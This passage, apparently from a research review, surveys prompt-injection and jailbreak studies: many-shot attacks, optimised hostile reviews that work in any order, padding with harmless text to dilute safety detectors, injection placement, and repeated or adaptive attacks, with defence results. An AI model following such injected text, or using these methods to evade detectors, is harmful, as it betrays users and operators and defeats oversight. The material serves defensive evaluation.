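
Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the operator can let them reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested many-shot attacks on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. With harmful requests, the attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. Rephrasing the requests in the past tense raised the rate to as much as 25%, and more reasoning did not clearly lower it. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, since some answers counted as violations contained only general information.

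Attackers can also target the model's reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues added text to 64-shot attacks to make the model reason less, which worked well against o1-mini and less well against o1-preview.

Evidence about the latest models is indirect. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested models including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro against jailbreaks, and reports that higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak. It also notes that companies usually protect hosted models with additional defences. No one appears to have published how attack success varies with the number of shots for any 2026 flagship model, so the 2024 figures are poor guides to how many shots an attacker would need today.

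### From a user to a third party

Even some users cannot carry out the basic many-shot attack, because it needs direct programming access to the model, and ordinary chat websites do not let people insert an invented conversation history. A third party faces further obstacles, since the examples arrive inside a document, usually without real turn markers, and someone else writes the question the model answers.

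No published study appears to have measured how an attack's success rate changes as more such examples are placed in a retrieved document or a tool's output. Anil and colleagues mention that a model's context could include a poisoned textbook, but they did not test this.

Zaremba and colleagues ran the closest test in another experiment. They gave the o1 models arithmetic and other mathematics problems, along with a block of text and an instruction to ignore it. The adversary controlled only that block and filled it with examples of wrong answers to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer, or multiply the right answer by seven. The attack succeeded more often as the number of tokens in the block increased. For any fixed number of tokens, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

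This shows that examples can influence a model even from a part of the input that has no authority. But the test differs from a real injection because these models were told to ignore the block, whereas an assistant summarising a document has to read it. The examples also contained explicit instructions and arguments for the wrong answer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of imitation from that of a repeated command.

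In another test, Zaremba and colleagues inserted instructions into a web page that the model used to answer a question. Repeating the instructions more times made the attack easier, unlike in the experiments on Laya and on AI paper reviewers. More reasoning again reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) also found that more reasoning generally helped open reasoning models resist prompt injection.

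*ChatInject* (2025) put invented conversations between a user and an assistant into tool output. The conversations lead up to the adversary's instruction, and some versions imitate the model's own turn markers. Each attack uses a single persuasive conversation, so it does not depend on accumulating examples.

A third party would need a lot of space for the examples. Ackerman and Panickssery's estimate works out to about 125 tokens per shot. At that rate, 128 shots take 16,000 tokens and 256 take 32,000, although yes/no examples can be much shorter. The online shop's 100-token review could not hold even one typical example, and all 100 reviews together would hold only 80. A long report, a code repository or a web page has enough space. These figures are for examples placed together in one block, as in the experiments. It is unknown whether the examples would still work if an adversary scattered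 them among honest reviews.

For many injections, an adversary would have little reason to include hundreds of examples. The examples serve to overcome a model's training to refuse harmful requests, but models do not normally refuse to recommend a rival's product. The method would matter more to a third party whose payload requests something the model is trained to refuse, or who faces a model trained to ignore instructions in documents but not to ignore patterns in them.

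## A small injected part in a long input

In the online shop, the adversary's review is only 1% of the input, but it can have more influence than that share suggests. If the review contains an instruction, that instruction competes with the operator's, which is even shorter than the review.

### One hostile source among many

In *ObliInjection*, Wang, Jia and Gong (2025) studied applications that join text from several sources, such as product reviews, news articles or retrieved passages. The adversary controls one source but doesn't know where it will appear in the input, what the other sources contain, how many there are or how the operator words the instruction. The adversary knows only the general task, for instance that the tool summarises reviews of a certain product.

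The hostile review has a short, plain instruction in the middle, which tells the model to output a fixed sentence calling the product useless. Optimised tokens surround it. The ones in front are there to make the model disregard the text before the review, and the ones behind do the same for the text after it. A search chooses these tokens by minimising a loss:

*L*(*x*) = E[−log *P*(*r* | *s*, *D*)]

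Here *x* is the hostile review, *r* is the sentence the adversary wants, *s* is the operator's instruction, and *D* is a set of reviews, including *x*, in random order. *P* is the probability that the model answers with *r*, and E is the average over random choices of honest reviews and random orders. The loss is 0 if the model always answers with *r*.

Averaging the logarithms penalises a text that works only in the right place. Suppose there are two possible orders. One candidate makes the wanted sentence 90% likely in the first order and 0.01% likely in the second, which gives a loss of 4.66 with natural logarithms. Another makes it 30% likely in both, for a loss of 1.20. The search ranks the second candidate higher, even though the first has the higher average probability.

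The adversary can't see the honest reviews, so they use another model to generate some, along with a plausible instruction. 100 reviews can appear in about 10¹⁵⁸ orders, too many to try, so each round of the search uses a small random sample. A candidate may do well in one sample by luck, so the search keeps the five best candidates, scores them again in every round and ranks them by their running average. After 200 rounds, it tests the finalists on newly generated reviews and keeps the most successful one.

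Wang and colleagues compared this attack with three older ones on seven open models. The Combined Attack is the handwritten mixture of tricks that Liu and colleagues tested in 2023. Neural Exec and JudgeDeceiver also optimise their text, but Neural Exec assumes one fixed order, and JudgeDeceiver varies only the position of the hostile text. The table gives the average ASR in percent when the adversary controls a single source. The fourth and fifth rows are versions of the new attack, each with one part removed.

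| Attack | 100 product reviews | 6 news articles | 10 Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Attack | 5.9 | 22.2 | 26.9 |
| Neural Exec | 7.1 | 36.5 | 20.5 |
| JudgeDeceiver | 56.8 | 40.1 | 48.5 |
| New search, one fixed order | 90.8 | 85.3 | 91.0 |
| Old search, random orders | 28.0 | 61.5 | 55.7 |
| Full ObliInjection | 99.0 | 98.7 | 99.6 |

The full attack succeeded at least 93.8% of the time on every model and task. Wang and colleagues contrast this with rates of 7.0% for Neural Exec and 0.2% for JudgeDeceiver on the 100 reviews, but those figures are for Llama 4 Scout alone, the model on which JudgeDeceiver did worst. Most of the improvement seems to come from the better search, which reached 90.8% on the reviews with one fixed order. But using random orders helped a lot on some models, raising the rate on Mistral-7B from 64.2% to 99.2%.

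JudgeDeceiver's search used sets of only ten reviews, but the resulting text still worked in sets of 100. Cutting the adversary's part from a tenth of the reviews to a hundredth therefore barely weakened the attack. These fractions count reviews, not tokens. The honest reviews averaged 40 tokens, so a longer hostile review would take up more than 1% of the input. Comparing results across the three tasks is less informative because the tasks differ in other ways. The handwritten attack did worst among 100 reviews, as it would if a small share made an attack weaker, but JudgeDeceiver did best there.

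### What the adversary needs for this attack

The search needs white-box access, meaning that the adversary can run the model and compute how each token affects its output, which is possible for any open model. For six of the seven models, the search took less than four hours on one A100, a common data-centre chip. The adversary doesn't have to repeat it for each target. A text optimised for ten products succeeded 97.1% of the time on 90 others.

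An adversary attacking a closed model has to optimise the text on several open models and hope that it transfers. Using more open models helps, and success on Falcon3-7B, which the search had not used, rose from 0% with one open model to 95.6% with four. A text optimised on five open models succeeded only 24.0% of the time on GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues raised this to 95.2% by also using the token probabilities that OpenAI's API returns, which took 120,000 queries. The resulting text succeeded 87.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A shop reviewer who can't query the shop's model, or who gets only finished summaries from it, has a chance of success closer to 24%.

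Wang and colleagues also tried several defences on the product reviews. One removes a review at random, generates a summary, repeats this 50 times and takes the majority result. The attack still succeeded 99.3% of the time, as expected, since a random removal drops the hostile review only about once in a hundred tries. Labelling the start of each review left the rate at 96.3%. SecAlign, a method that fine-tunes a model to prefer legitimate answers over injected ones, lowered the success rate from 99.4% to 63.8% on Llama 3 8B. Further training on examples of this attack lowered it to 53.3%, but it rose to 81.0% when the attacker built the hostile review slightly differently.

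### Adding harmless text around the same injection

These results show that an injection can succeed even when it makes up a small part of the input, but they don't show how much the small share itself reduces its chance of success. *LongPIBench* includes a test that adds harmless text around the same injection.

The benchmark covers four jobs with long documents: reviewing scientific papers, screening résumés, reviewing code changes and summarising email threads. Each has 100 synthetic documents, which GPT-5 wrote section by section to keep them coherent, and a set of real ones, such as rejected conference papers and Enron emails. The documents run from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, while older benchmarks mostly used tens to a few hundred. Depending on the job, the attacker wants a high score for the paper, a place on the shortlist, approval of the code or a link in the email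 summary.

One plain sentence asking for a high score makes up about 0.1% of a 10,000-token paper. It worked on all 100 synthetic papers with Llama 3.1 8B, on 59% with GPT-4.1 and on 48% with GPT-4o. On email summaries, plain instructions almost never worked on the two GPT models, but an injection that claimed to come from someone in authority succeeded 68% to 69% of the time. The paper-review version of that injection is more than 100 words long, so its length could explain part of its advantage. The authority injection also works on newer models. Averaged over the four jobs, it succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6, while the same outcomes occurred 8% of the time without an attack.

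In the length test, the model reviewed the same papers with the same injected text at three lengths: the abstract alone, the abstract with two other sections, and the whole paper. The table gives the ASR in percent without a defence and with each of three defences. SecInfer uses extra computation when the model answers. PromptLocate runs after a detector and removes the passage it classifies as injected. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to follow only the trusted instruction.

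| Text the model read | No defence | SecInfer | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92 | 92 | 13 | 0 |
| Abstract and two sections | 93 | 93 | 19 | 2 |
| Full paper, length test | 98 | 91 | 45 | 78 |
| Full paper, main results | 100 | 100 | 56 | 100 |

The last row uses the benchmark's main results for paper reviewing, because the full-paper figures in the length test look wrong. Those figures all match the averages over the four jobs to the second decimal, so they probably don't describe paper reviewing alone. If the main results are the right comparison, MetaSecAlign stopped every attack on an abstract but none on a full paper.

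Either way, the added text hardly changed the undefended model, which followed the injection almost every time at any length. Two of the defences did get worse. SecInfer had already failed on the abstracts, although it had allowed at most 1% of attacks on three older benchmarks with short inputs, so its failure must come mainly from something other than length, such as the attack's wording or the task. This is a reason to be cautious about the benchmark paper's broader claim that long inputs explain why defences do so much worse on it than on older tests.

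The length test also covers only one job, one attack and models of eight billion parameters, and the results for MetaSecAlign 8B may not carry over to its 70-billion-parameter version. The undefended model started at 92%, which left little room for an increase, and a weaker attack might have shown an effect of length in either direction. The test doesn't identify a mechanism, but *LongPIBench* suggests two that could both apply. The added text may dilute the signal the defence relies on, and it may also have an effect by changing the relative positions of the injected text and the trusted instruction.

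### How dilution works

Dilution is the weakening of a safeguard's signal as harmless text is added around the injected text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) traced it inside several detectors of harmful content, such as requests for help with a crime. These detectors don't look for injected instructions, so they wouldn't treat a review that tells the model to praise a rival's product as harmful, whatever its length. Dilution may well work the same way in a detector trained to find injections, but *LongGuard* didn't test one.

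Chen and colleagues placed short harmful texts in harmless Wikipedia passages and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. As the inputs grew longer, the share of harmful inputs that 15 detectors caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average. The share of harmless inputs they correctly passed fell by only 1.3 points, so the detectors didn't simply become erratic. The drop in detection varied widely. WildGuard went from catching 86% of harmful inputs to almost none, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard went from 84% to 69%.

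The first step of the mechanism is attention. A detector's attention weights over the tokens it has read must add up to one, so every additional token takes some weight from the others. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens, and each gets 100 times the raw weight of a harmless token. Among 200 harmless tokens, the passage receives 5,000 / 5,200, or 96% of the attention. Among 20,000, it receives 5,000 / 25,000, or 20%. Each harmful token still gets 100 times the weight of a harmless one, but there are now so many harmless tokens that together they receive most of the attention.

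Chen and colleagues examined the internals of six detectors and found that attention to the harmful text fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the input became 128 times longer. The harmful text's share of the input fell by much more.

Before it answers, the detector computes one score for "unsafe" and one for "safe", then gives the answer with the higher score. As attention fell, the "unsafe" score minus the "safe" score shrank in all six detectors. For many inputs the difference dropped below zero, and the answer changed from "unsafe" to "safe".

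A longer input might also make a detector less accurate for reasons unrelated to dilution. To test this, Chen and colleagues filled the same lengths with copies of the harmful text, so the input grew but the harmful share stayed at 100%. The table shows the percentage of harmful inputs the detectors caught.

| What fills the input | 256 words | 32,768 words | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | 76.0 | 25.1 | 50.9 |
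| Copies of the harmful text | 85.4 | 67.5 | 17.9 |

With copies, attention to the harmful text did not fall, and the gap between the scores did not shrink systematically. The 17.9-point drop suggests that length alone accounts for roughly a third of the loss and dilution for most of the rest. The split is rough because the two series start from different levels.

In two further experiments, Chen and colleagues changed how much of the input the detectors were given. On full inputs of about 8,000 words or more, the six detectors caught 47.8% of the harmful texts. The rate rose to 70.2% when they were given only the harmful text, and fell to 24.0% when they were given only an equal amount of harmless filler. The detectors therefore improved because the harmful text was all they were given, not because the input was shorter. They still flagged 24.0% of inputs when nothing harmful was visible,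 which suggests that some apparent catches in long inputs are false alarms, triggered by harmless text in an input that also contains harmful text.

The other intervention multiplied the attention that a few components of each detector gave to the harmful text. Multiplying it by eight raised the catch rate by 6.4 points, while doing the same to randomly chosen components had no effect. This is evidence that attention plays a causal role. But the gain is small next to the 50 points that the detectors lost, so these few components can't explain the whole loss.

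Harmless text around the injected text did not weaken the attack on the undefended model in *LongPIBench*. This needs explaining, because if dilution draws attention away from the injected text, it should weaken the attack as well as the detector, and the adversary would gain nothing. Differences in training may be the reason. Developers want assistants to find and use a single relevant sentence in a long document, but, as Chen and colleagues point out, they train and test safety detectors almost entirely on short text. Training the same detector on long inputs would test this explanation, but *LongGuard* only tried fixes that need no training.

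### Padding between the operator's rules and the attack

The operator's instructions are also a small part of a long input. Many operators put safety rules in the system prompt at the start, and every document the model reads comes between those rules and its answer. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, tested how well such rules hold up in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, by inserting up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and a jailbreak.

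Without padding, the bare model resisted about 44% of attacks. A system prompt with safety rules raised that to about 65%, and one that summarised a longer set of principles raised it to about 87%. This advantage shrank as the padding grew, and eventually the model with safety rules did worse than the bare model with the same amount of padding.

Lowet and Kurzeja expected the advantage to shrink, because earlier research had found that models attend less to the system prompt as a conversation goes on. But this dilution doesn't explain why the rules ended up doing harm, since a prompt with no influence left should have the same effect as no prompt. Their experiment doesn't show what else was happening.

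Padding had a mixed effect on the bare model, which resisted 44.8% of attacks with no padding, 52.5% with 8,192 tokens, 45.9% with 32,768 and 35.9% with 65,536. Lowet and Kurzeja tested padding with this jailbreak because padding changed the results of the other jailbreaks so much, even on the bare model, that comparisons were hard to interpret. The test therefore covered one kind of jailbreak on one small model and did not include injections.

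They compared the system prompts with small trained additions to the model that act on every token it processes. These additions stayed effective at every length, which makes sense if system prompts become less effective because they are far from the attack. An operator who can't retrain the model could repeat the rules nearer the end of the input. Anil and colleagues successfully used warnings against many-shot attacks, but they placed them both before and after the attack, so we can't tell from their results whether the later position matters.

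### Harmless text as a tool for the attacker

An attacker who controls enough of the input can add the harmless text themselves. The NINJA jailbreak, from *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025), works this way. The attacker picks up to five keywords from a harmful request and has a language model write innocent passages about them, for instance in the style of a textbook. The full input is the harmful request followed by thousands of tokens of these passages. Unlike in the many-shot attack, the input contains no harmful examples.

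The table gives the percentage of 80 harmful requests that each model fulfilled, first without added text and then with it.

| Model | Request alone | With harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 54.5 |

The increase for Gemini is about five requests out of 80, so it could be due to chance. As the text grew longer, Mistral refused less often but also gave fewer useful answers to the harmful requests, and the second effect slightly outweighed the first. A long input can make a model worse at everything, including the harmful task, so the attack works only where the model's refusals weaken before its abilities do.

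Random HTML filler helped the attack much less than passages on the topic of the request. Shah and colleagues suspect that a model spreads its attention over relevant text and largely ignores the rest. But Chen and colleagues found that detectors caught about two to four percentage points more when the filler resembled the harmful text. Both groups offer explanations based on attention, but neither measured attention for the two kinds of filler. So far, relevant filler seems better for fooling the model but slightly worse for hiding from a detector.

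A third party could copy this jailbreak by burying an instruction in a long web page or report of their own. They might then control a large share of the input, even though the payload takes up only a line or two. The payload's share can therefore be small because the rest of the input comes from honest sources, or because the adversary deliberately surrounded it with harmless text. The harmless text would weaken a detector in both cases.

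### Where in the document the instruction sits

*LongPIBench* placed the same injected text at different positions in each type of document. For a paper, these were the introduction, the methods section and the conclusion. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent on undefended Llama 3.1 8B.

| Job | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Résumé screening | 100 | 100 | 100 |
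| Email summary | 62 | 71 | 70 |
| Code review | 53 | 85 | 87 |

The middle and the end did about equally well, and the front never did better than either. Only the difference for code review is large enough to rely on, because with 100 documents per job the margin of error can reach almost ten points on either side.

Other injection studies agree in part. The end also worked best on Laya and in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, where the middle had no advantage.

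Shah and colleagues got the opposite result for jailbreaks. In inputs of 20,000 tokens, the harmful request succeeded most often when it was at the beginning. On Llama 3.1, the success rate fell steadily as the request moved towards the end. On Qwen2.5, it was lowest when the request was in the middle. The model refused least often there, but it seemed to overlook the request instead of answering it.

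The detectors in *LongGuard* missed harmful text most often when it was in the middle of the input. In 256-word user prompts, they caught about 7 percentage points more of it at the two ends than in the middle. At about 16,000 words, the gap was 31 points. At twice that length, the catch rate at the very end fell from 55% to 31%, largely erasing its advantage over the middle.

In an agent, position can also mean the step at which the injected text arrives. Text that arrives early can influence every later step, but each new tool result adds more material after it. Text that arrives late is close to the agent's next action, but the agent may already have done most of its work. *LongPIBench* gives the model each document in a single call, so it doesn't test the effect of arrival time, though it notes that in agents an injection may spread from one step to the next or take effect after a delay.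 Shah and colleagues tested a browser agent based on GPT-4o, but they moved the harmful goal only within the prompt, not between steps. The goal worked better at the start of the prompt than at the end for every style of attack they tried.

### Why studies disagree about the best position

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the attackers face different obstacles. A jailbreaker has to overcome the model's training to refuse. Shah and colleagues suggest that in safety training a harmful request usually comes right before the refusal, so a request followed by thousands of harmless tokens looks unlike anything the model learned to refuse. An adversary who injects a harmless-sounding instruction instead has to displace the operator's instruction. The operator's instruction typically comes before the document, so an instruction injected near the document's end is closer to the answer.

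In a sandwich defence, the operator repeats the instruction after the document, so that it comes last instead of the injection. *LongPIBench* tested this, and the average ASR over the four jobs fell only from 98% to 96%, which suggests that the injection didn't succeed just because it came last. The injection in that test claimed authority, so the model may have followed it because of its wording. A plain instruction might depend more on its position.

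The positions also differ in the kind of text around them. In the résumé test, the front was the education section and the end was a footnote. In the email test, the middle was inside an attachment. A model may treat a sentence in a footnote differently from one in a list of degrees, regardless of how many tokens follow it. Other documents, the user's question or a repeated instruction can also come after a document, so its end is not always the end of the input.

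Adding a detector can change an attacker's best position for an injected instruction. Suppose an instruction at the end of a long document succeeds 90% of the time once it reaches the model, and one in the middle succeeds 80% of the time. If the detector misses 40% of instructions at the end and 70% of those in the middle, the overall success rates are 36% at the end and 56% in the middle. Tests of the model alone and tests of the detector alone can therefore give different best positions, even when both are accurate.

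An adversary who posts a review often can't choose its position, because the shop decides how to sort the reviews. Some operators may shuffle them to prevent anyone from exploiting the order. Shuffling could help against a handwritten instruction that works mainly at the end, but it would do little against the text that Wang and colleagues optimised, because their search minimised the loss over random orders and their success rates are already averages over 50 random shuffles of each set.

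## Repeated attempts

An adversary whose review usually fails may still succeed eventually. Each new summary gives the same review another chance, because the model's output is partly random and the shop may reorder the reviews. The adversary can also post on other products' pages. Limits on a review's length and its share of the input don't limit the number of attempts.

### How the chances add up

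Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. Cutting the chance per attempt to 0.1% only delays the adversary, who then needs about 1,000 attempts to reach 63%.

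Retrying can also be useless. Suppose the shop's assistant always follows the injection on 1% of product pages and never follows it on the others. A test on randomly chosen pages would again find an ASR of 1%. But an adversary who keeps trying on one page still has only a 1% chance of success after 100 attempts, because every attempt on that page has the same result. Trying 100 different pages instead would bring the chance of at least one success back to about 63%.

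Real attacks usually lie between these two cases. If *p* is 2% on half the pages and 0 on the rest, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts on one random page have only a 43% chance of at least one success. When *p* differs between situations but stays fixed within each, the true chance is never higher than the formula gives for the average *p*. The chance can be higher if the adversary learns. An adversary whose success rate per attempt is 1% for the first 50 attempts and 5% for the next 50 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

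### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and attempted more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models.

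The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools such as email, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer through screenshots. In each, participants wrote one piece of text that an outsider could plausibly control, such as a code comment. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant writes part of a marketing email that has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

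In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. A program checked the action and a language model graded the reply. Nine scenarios used only one of these checks.

The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants knew which action they had to trigger and could see the conversation so far, which real attackers often can't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks in which the agent takes a single turn. But the rates may understate how often attacks succeeded, because they were calculated over all attempts, and unsubmitted successes counted as failures.

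Despite the low rate for Opus 4.5, participants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the contest. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of 324 per scenario. If those attempts had been independent, evenly spread and equally likely to work in every scenario, they would have broken it in about 30 scenarios. Participants chose what to attack, so uneven effort may explain some of the difference, but the difference also suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others.

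The chance of success varied between texts. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, at least half worked again. By comparison, only about one in 200 of all attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded. An adversary therefore gains more from searching for a good text than from resubmitting a bad one, and once they find a good one, they may need only a few more tries to succeed again.

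Attackers can do some of that searching on a model other than their target. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the tested attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, a weak open model, worked on Opus 4.5.

The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, interprets this as evidence that more effort always produces more successes. But the count includes repeated successes in the same scenario, so it could keep growing even if attacks stopped succeeding in new scenarios.

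Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Rates by number of attempts

Some developers' system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, show how attack success rates rise with repeated attempts. The table compares these rates, in percent, for four of Anthropic's Claude models with the rates the formula gives for independent attempts. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for the other two models from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

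| Model and card | Setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Tool use | 4.7 | 33.6 within 10 | 38.2 |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Tool use | 4.7 | 63.0 within 100 | 99.2 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 17.8 | 78.6 within 200 | Over 99.9 |
| Opus 4.8, in the July 2026 card for Opus 5 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 0.5 | 5.5 within 15 | 7.2 |
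| Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 0.2 | 2.0 within 15 | 3.0 |

Every measured success rate is below the formula's prediction but far above the single-attempt rate. For Opus 4.5, ten attempts behaved almost as if they were independent. After 100 attempts, more than a third of the attacks had still failed, whereas the formula predicts fewer than one in a hundred. Attacks probably succeeded early in the easy cases, leaving cases in which further attempts had little chance.

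Added safeguards lowered the attack success rate at 200 attempts for Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without the added safeguards. VentureBeat also reports, from the May 2026 card for Opus 4.8, that an adaptive attacker in coding tasks succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The newer model may have been more vulnerable in coding tasks, or the attack may have been stronger.

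A safeguard can look much better on one attempt than over many. Suppose it cuts *p* from 10% to 3%, a reduction of 70%. The adversary's chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts falls only from 99.5% to 78%.

The July card also compares Opus 5 with other companies' models on the Gray Swan benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Later in 2026, Gray Swan published its own comparison in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest attack success rate within 15 attempts, at 2.3%, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. The attacks may have changed since July, so the 2.3% is not directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5.

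Opus 5 also had an attack success rate of zero in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent meets, the result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. An adversary who can choose where to attack would look for the scenarios in which the model fails.

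### Attackers who learn from failure

At the success rates of the fixed injections in *BrowseSafe++*, the test of web-browsing agents, at least one of 64 independent attempts would succeed 27% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 73% of the time against Sonnet 5. The adaptive attacker's actual success rates were 65% and 31%. The comparison is rough because the fixed injections may have been better or worse than the adaptive attacker's first drafts, but the attacker's learning seems to have more than made up for the hard cases on GPT-5.5 and not on Sonnet 5.

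*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents an attacker that uses feedback. A language model rewrites the injected instruction using ten strategies, such as disguising it as an author's note, and tries several versions of each. If all of them fail, it revises them, making the text less conspicuous if a defence detected it and more forceful if the target model ignored it.

The table gives the average ASR in percent across 13 sets of tasks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The plain attack only inserts the instruction. PISanitizer and PromptArmor try to remove injected text, PromptGuard tries to detect it, and SecAlign++ is a model trained to resist injections.

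| Defence | Plain attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 99 |
| PISanitizer | 11 | 86 |
| PromptArmor | 50 | 92 |
| PromptGuard | 30 | 92 |
| SecAlign++ | 4 | 21 |

Of the eight defences tested, only Attention Tracker kept the adaptive attack's success rate near zero. However, this detector flagged so many harmless inputs that the application's average score on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 15%.

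The plain attack had one try and the adaptive attack had many, so the table doesn't separate the effect of more attempts from that of better ones. Two older attacks, PAIR and TAP, also make repeated attempts, but against PISanitizer on one set of questions, each succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 85% for the adaptive attack. The number of attempts alone therefore doesn't explain the adaptive attack's success, unless it made many more attempts than they did.

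Geng and colleagues tested leading commercial models with only the plain attack and one set of questions. The attack succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-5, 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83% against Gemini 3 Pro. In the Arena, the success rate against Sonnet 4.5 was 1.0%. The attackers' different goals may explain much of this gap. Geng and colleagues asked for things such as an advertisement or a false error message and avoided requests that a model would refuse, while Arena participants had to trigger a harmful action and usually conceal it.

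Automated attackers can succeed without learning by trying many random variations of a prompt and keeping any that works, a method called best-of-N sampling. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues used it for jailbreaking and found that success rose with the number of samples, following a power law. Newer attackers are also trained. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to attack through self-play, which OpenAI uses to find weaknesses before release. OpenAI's latest models already scored so high on the common robustness tests that their results could no longer be used to distinguish between the models.

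### The figure an operator needs

A single-attempt attack success rate doesn't show whether failures are spread out or concentrated in a few situations. In 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment, but reported the percentage of individual attacks that succeeded. For Opus 4.5, this was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the original ones and 1.4% with improved ones. A rate of 1.4% could mean that the attacker succeeded once or twice in every environment, or that every attempt succeeded in 1.4% of environments and none succeeded elsewhere.

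If a single successful injection can do the damage, for instance by leaking a password, the operator needs to estimate the chance that at least one succeeds in the number of attempts an adversary could realistically make. That estimate should come from tests that use the operator's own tools and safeguards, and an attacker who adapts to them.

If the harm adds up, as when each manipulated summary costs the shop a sale, the average number of successes matters more. That number is *k* times the average *p*, whether or not the attempts are independent, so 1,000 attempts at 0.5% produce five successes on average. Dziemian argues that even a rate of 0.5% is serious because an agent may process thousands of external inputs a day. But most of those inputs contain no attack. If an agent reads 5,000 inputs a day and one in a thousand contains an attack, a 0.5% ASR means about nine successful attacks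 a year.

The operator can also reduce the number of attempts. The shop could generate one summary a week and show it to everyone, so an unchanged review would have one chance a week to succeed instead of one per visitor. But a successful attack would then reach every visitor that week.

Repeated attempts also give a detector more chances to notice the adversary. If it catches each attempt 20% of the time, 20 independent attempts have a 99% chance of raising at least one alarm, and the shop can then block the account. False alarms also accumulate when a detector checks many honest reviews. An adversary who has practised on another model may need only one or two attempts on the shop, and the detector would probably miss them.

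## Limits on input length as a defence

The simplest way to restrict an adversary is to accept less text. A shop can limit the length of reviews, and a chat service the length of messages, without retraining the model or adding a second model. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* guide for developers recommends limiting how much text a user can enter because this helps avoid prompt injection.

The case for a limit rests on three premises:

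- The attack needs length, so it fails if the adversary has little room.
- The limit binds the adversary and not only the user.
- The remaining text is enough for the task.

If either of the first two is false, the attack still gets through, and if the last is false, the application can no longer perform its task.

### Which attacks a limit can stop

A limit on input length works best against many-shot jailbreaks, whose strength follows a power law in the number of examples. At about 125 tokens per example, a 2,000-token message has room for 16, while the longest attacks that Ackerman and Panickssery tested used 28 to 48. A customer asking about a late parcel rarely needs 2,000 tokens. The limit has to cover the whole conversation, since 20 messages of that length could hold 320 examples. Even then, it only makes the attack harder, because an attacker who adds another jailbreak needs fewer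 examples.

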